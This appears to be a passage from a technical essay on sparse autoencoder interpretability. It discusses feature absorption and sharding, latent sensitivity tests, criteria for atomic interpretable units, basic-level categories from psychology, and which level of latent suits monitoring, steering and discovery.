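Another possibility is to call an exception arbitrary if it changes whenever someone retrains the SAE, a test that requires no human vocabulary. But when Makelov and colleagues compared the latents for name order across random seeds and training sets, they found more similarity than chance would predict. A boundary can evidently recur without meaning anything to people. Absorption could also recur if the sparsity penalty always favours the same common words.

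A causal definition is probably better. An exception is arbitrary, for a given task, if the model's later layers treat the excluded word just like the others. By that standard, the complaint about "short" seems justified for spelling, because swapping letter latents often changed the model's answer whatever the word was. But the split that Chanin and colleagues accept could also be arbitrary by that standard. Their prompts require the first letter as a capital, so the correct answer is "L" for both kinds of word, and later layers may not use the distinction.

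Zhang and Wang describe a possible example in an SAE for Pythia-160M, where one latent responds to "the" and another to possessives such as "whose". The first was active 316 times and the second 57 times, but they were active together only 7 times. Zhang and Wang added each latent's decoder direction to the model in 18 prompts where neither was naturally active. Both directions raised the score of the same chosen word, by 0.56 and 0.61 on average, and their effects had a cosine similarity of 0.94. They use the term *feature sharding* for several latents writing nearly the same direction in different contexts. The distinction between these two latents is standard grammar, but it seems to make little difference to the later layers. The evidence is thin, since it comes from one pair of latents and one target word.

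### Testing a latent without a label

If a latent misses some of the words it should cover, either the latent or its label could be at fault. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, avoid this problem by not using the label. They collect 15 short texts that activate a latent and ask GPT-4.1-mini to write ten similar ones. The latent's *sensitivity* is the share of the new texts that activate it. They exclude latents with fewer than 15 examples in two million tokens and those that often stopped activating when the examples were shortened.

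Their main test used an SAE for Gemma 2 2B with about a million latents. Of the 10,000 latents they sampled, 2,061 remained after the exclusions. Most scored well, but sensitivity correlated at only 0.24 with a standard automated interpretability score. Of the 1,347 latents with an interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 responded to half or fewer of the new texts, including 23 that responded to a fifth or fewer.

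A low score could simply mean that the generated texts were poor imitations. To check, Tian and colleagues had people compare 62 texts that had failed to activate a latent with texts that had succeeded, without telling them which were which. The raters called 79% of the failed texts indistinguishable from the latent's real examples. They said the same of 83% of additional real examples, so they could hardly tell which texts activated a latent.

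Sensitivity also fell as SAEs got wider, from an average of 0.92–0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 in those with a million. The two groups aren't fully comparable, because the exclusions removed 79% of the latents in the wider SAEs and 51% in the narrower ones. At a fixed width, sensitivity was higher in SAEs with a higher L0, as was the recall of the first-letter latents. Tian and colleagues treat absorption as one cause of low sensitivity. It may not be the only one, because sensitivity also fell with width in Matryoshka SAEs, which discourage absorption.

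This method still relies on human categories, because it uses a language model trained on human text to determine what counts as similar. It also doesn't favour any level of a hierarchy. A latent for animals, one for dogs and one for poodles could each have perfect sensitivity. The method penalises a latent for dogs other than poodles only if the generator writes about poodles. B's parent latent would score 0.80 if the generator chose S-words at the frequencies in the running example. If "short" were as rare as it is in real English, the score would be close to 1 and the gap would go unnoticed.

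### A list of concepts fixed in advance

Zhang and Wang, who want the level of detail fixed before evaluation, build a fuller framework around that requirement. They want an SAE's latents to serve as the basic units of an explanation, which they call *atomic interpretable units*. Five criteria relate these units to the chosen set of concepts:

- no two latents stand for the same concept;
- every concept has a latent;
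- each latent stands for only one concept;
- no latent is permanently inactive;
- few latents are active on any one input.

The last criterion, sparsity, differs from the others because it rests on what people can read. An explanation with a thousand terms is useless to a reader even if every term is clear. This argument for sparsity would hold even if the model's internal representations weren't sparse.

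The other criteria show what happens when the number of latents is wrong. If there are fewer latents than concepts, some concepts are missing or share a latent. If there are more, the extra latents are inactive or duplicate others. In a hierarchy, though, the right number depends entirely on which concepts are listed. A latent for dogs is extra if the list contains only "animal", and it combines several concepts if the list contains only breeds.

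If fixing the level of detail means choosing a single level, the framework may even favour composites. A list of dog breeds has no entry for "dog", so one latent per breed, each including the dog direction, meets the criteria for correspondence. A separate latent for dogs would match no concept on the list. The framework supports A only when someone lists both a parent concept and its child.

Zhang and Wang leave it to the person who wants the explanation to write the list. In practice, whoever sets the SAE's width partly determines what goes on it, since wider SAEs tend to have narrower latents. The list also depends on the language model that writes the labels. In their test, one language model describes a latent from its strong activations, and a second uses the description to try to rank three new texts by how strongly they activate the latent. Zhang and Wang accept that the scores depend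 on both models and on the level of detail. If the first model described B's parent latent as "words that start with S", the second would make a mistake only in the rare cases where "short" was among the three texts.

Zhang and Wang ran this test on more than 600 SAEs, dividing latents by *dominance*, the average share of an input's total activation that a latent supplies. The most dominant quarter were harder to describe. The second model got the order exactly right 61.8% of the time for these latents and 64.1% for the rest, compared with 17% for guessing. This small gap varied with the type of SAE. It was largest for BatchTopK SAEs, at 5.9 points, and was not significant for Gated and JumpReLU SAEs. The gap persisted when they compared latents that were active equally often, so how common the concepts are doesn't fully explain it. Absorption could contribute, because a parent latent that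 fails to activate on some examples of its concept is harder to predict from its label, but so could latents that mix unrelated concepts.

On average, the latents that contribute most to the reconstruction match their human labels slightly less well than other latents do. An unweighted average over all latents would hide this.

### Dogs, animals and poodles

In *Basic Objects in Natural Categories*, psychologists Rosch, Mervis and colleagues (1976) argued that people's categories for concrete objects are far from arbitrary, and that each taxonomy has one *basic* level, which people use by default. For example, someone who sees a poodle will usually call it a dog rather than an animal or a poodle.

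Rosch and colleagues hold that basic categories carry the most information and have the highest *cue validity*, meaning that an object's properties are the best guide to its category at that level. In a strict hierarchy, however, every dog is an animal, so barking can never make "dog" more probable than "animal", and a measure based only on that probability would always favour the most general category. The measure also has to count what a category lets people predict. In an invented example, half of the objects someone meets are animals, 10% are dogs and 1% are poodles, and knowing the category lets the person guess 2, 12 or 13 further properties respectively. Multiplying each number of properties by the category's frequency gives 1.0 for "animal", 1.2 for "dog" and 0.13 for "poodle", so the middle level scores highest.

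Corter and Gluck (1992) look for a connection between two reasons for having categories: usefulness to the organism and efficient storage of information. The second reason resembles the argument from description length and also depends on how often each concept occurs. The best level should therefore change with experience, as Tanaka and Taylor (1991) found. In their own field, experts used specific names as often as basic ones and recognised specific categories just as quickly.

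Sawyer, Roberts and Moore (2025), in *Basic Category Usage in Vision Language Models*, tested whether vision language models have a similar preference. They showed 28,250 images from 565 basic categories to two models, Llama 3.2 Vision Instruct (11B) and Molmo 7B-D, and asked for a description of the main subject "in minimal words". Llama's answers contained the basic name 60% of the time and Molmo's 52%. When the prompt told the models to answer as experts, the rates fell to 54% and 49%. Sawyer and colleagues conclude that the models have acquired both the human preference for basic names and the shift away from them that comes with expertise.

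The evidence is weaker than that conclusion suggests. Sawyer and colleagues set 50% as the minimum for a preference, and Molmo barely passes. The remaining answers include synonyms and mistakes as well as more general or specific names, so the rates don't directly compare the three levels. The expert prompt also made the models spend part of a 30-token limit on announcing their expertise, which may have cut some descriptions short. (The drops are statistically significant, though the reported test statistics, 77 and 17, are much larger than the 14 and 7 that the published counts give.)

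Even a strong preference would concern only the words a model produces. A model trained on human text should say "dog" more often than "poodle" because people do, whatever units it uses internally. The expert prompt changed the level of the answers while the image and the model's weights stayed the same. If one model can describe a picture at more than one level, its usual choice of words is poor evidence that only one of those levels is real inside it.

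The human default has some value as a guide to what people will expect from a label. By that standard, absorption would be worse at some levels than at others. If "dog" is the basic category, readers need a latent that is active on all dogs, so it would be bad for a poodle latent to absorb "dog". They may not mind if the dog latent absorbs "animal". The same person could then reasonably want something like dictionary A below the basic level and something like dictionary B above it.

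### Levels for monitoring, steering and discovery

Monitoring a model for harmful requests requires a latent at the general level with high recall. If a narrower latent, such as one for requests about poisons, absorbed some of those requests, the general latent's recall would fall. One could raise an alarm whenever any latent in a group is active, but this works only for the narrow latents included in the group. F1 isn't ideal here because it weights misses and false alarms equally, and a miss may be much worse.

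When people can label a concept in advance, they can train a probe on those labels instead of using an SAE. If all that matters is being active exactly when the label applies, the probe should be hard to beat. None of the SAEs that Chanin and colleagues tested matched the probes on first letters, and Zhang and Wang cite several other studies in which SAEs did worse than supervised methods on tasks chosen beforehand. Taken literally, then, the human-label standard favours probes over any level of an SAE. However, a probe needs labelled data, and its accuracy doesn't show that the model uses the property.

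Steering requires a unit that changes the intended behaviour and little else, so the right level depends on how broad the change should be. Making a model write about animals takes a different direction from making it write about poodles. Human labels matter less for this purpose. Makelov and colleagues reasoned that a dictionary could be useful for control even if people couldn't interpret its units, so their main test of control ignored what the latents meant. It measured how many latents an edit had to change and how much of the activation vector the edit replaced.

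In discovery, researchers have no label to begin with, so they can't train a probe. Zhang and Wang cite a 2026 position paper by Peng and colleagues that defends SAEs mainly on this ground. Narrow latents are often an advantage here, and gaps do less harm, because a researcher can still notice an unexpected concept from a latent that responds to only half its cases. But the label the researcher then writes may be too broad. Tian and colleagues point out that a researcher studying a "harmful request" latent with poor sensitivity mostly learns how the model handles the requests that activate it. Before claiming anything about harmful requests in general, the researcher would need to test the latent on new examples, including kinds of request missing from the original ones.
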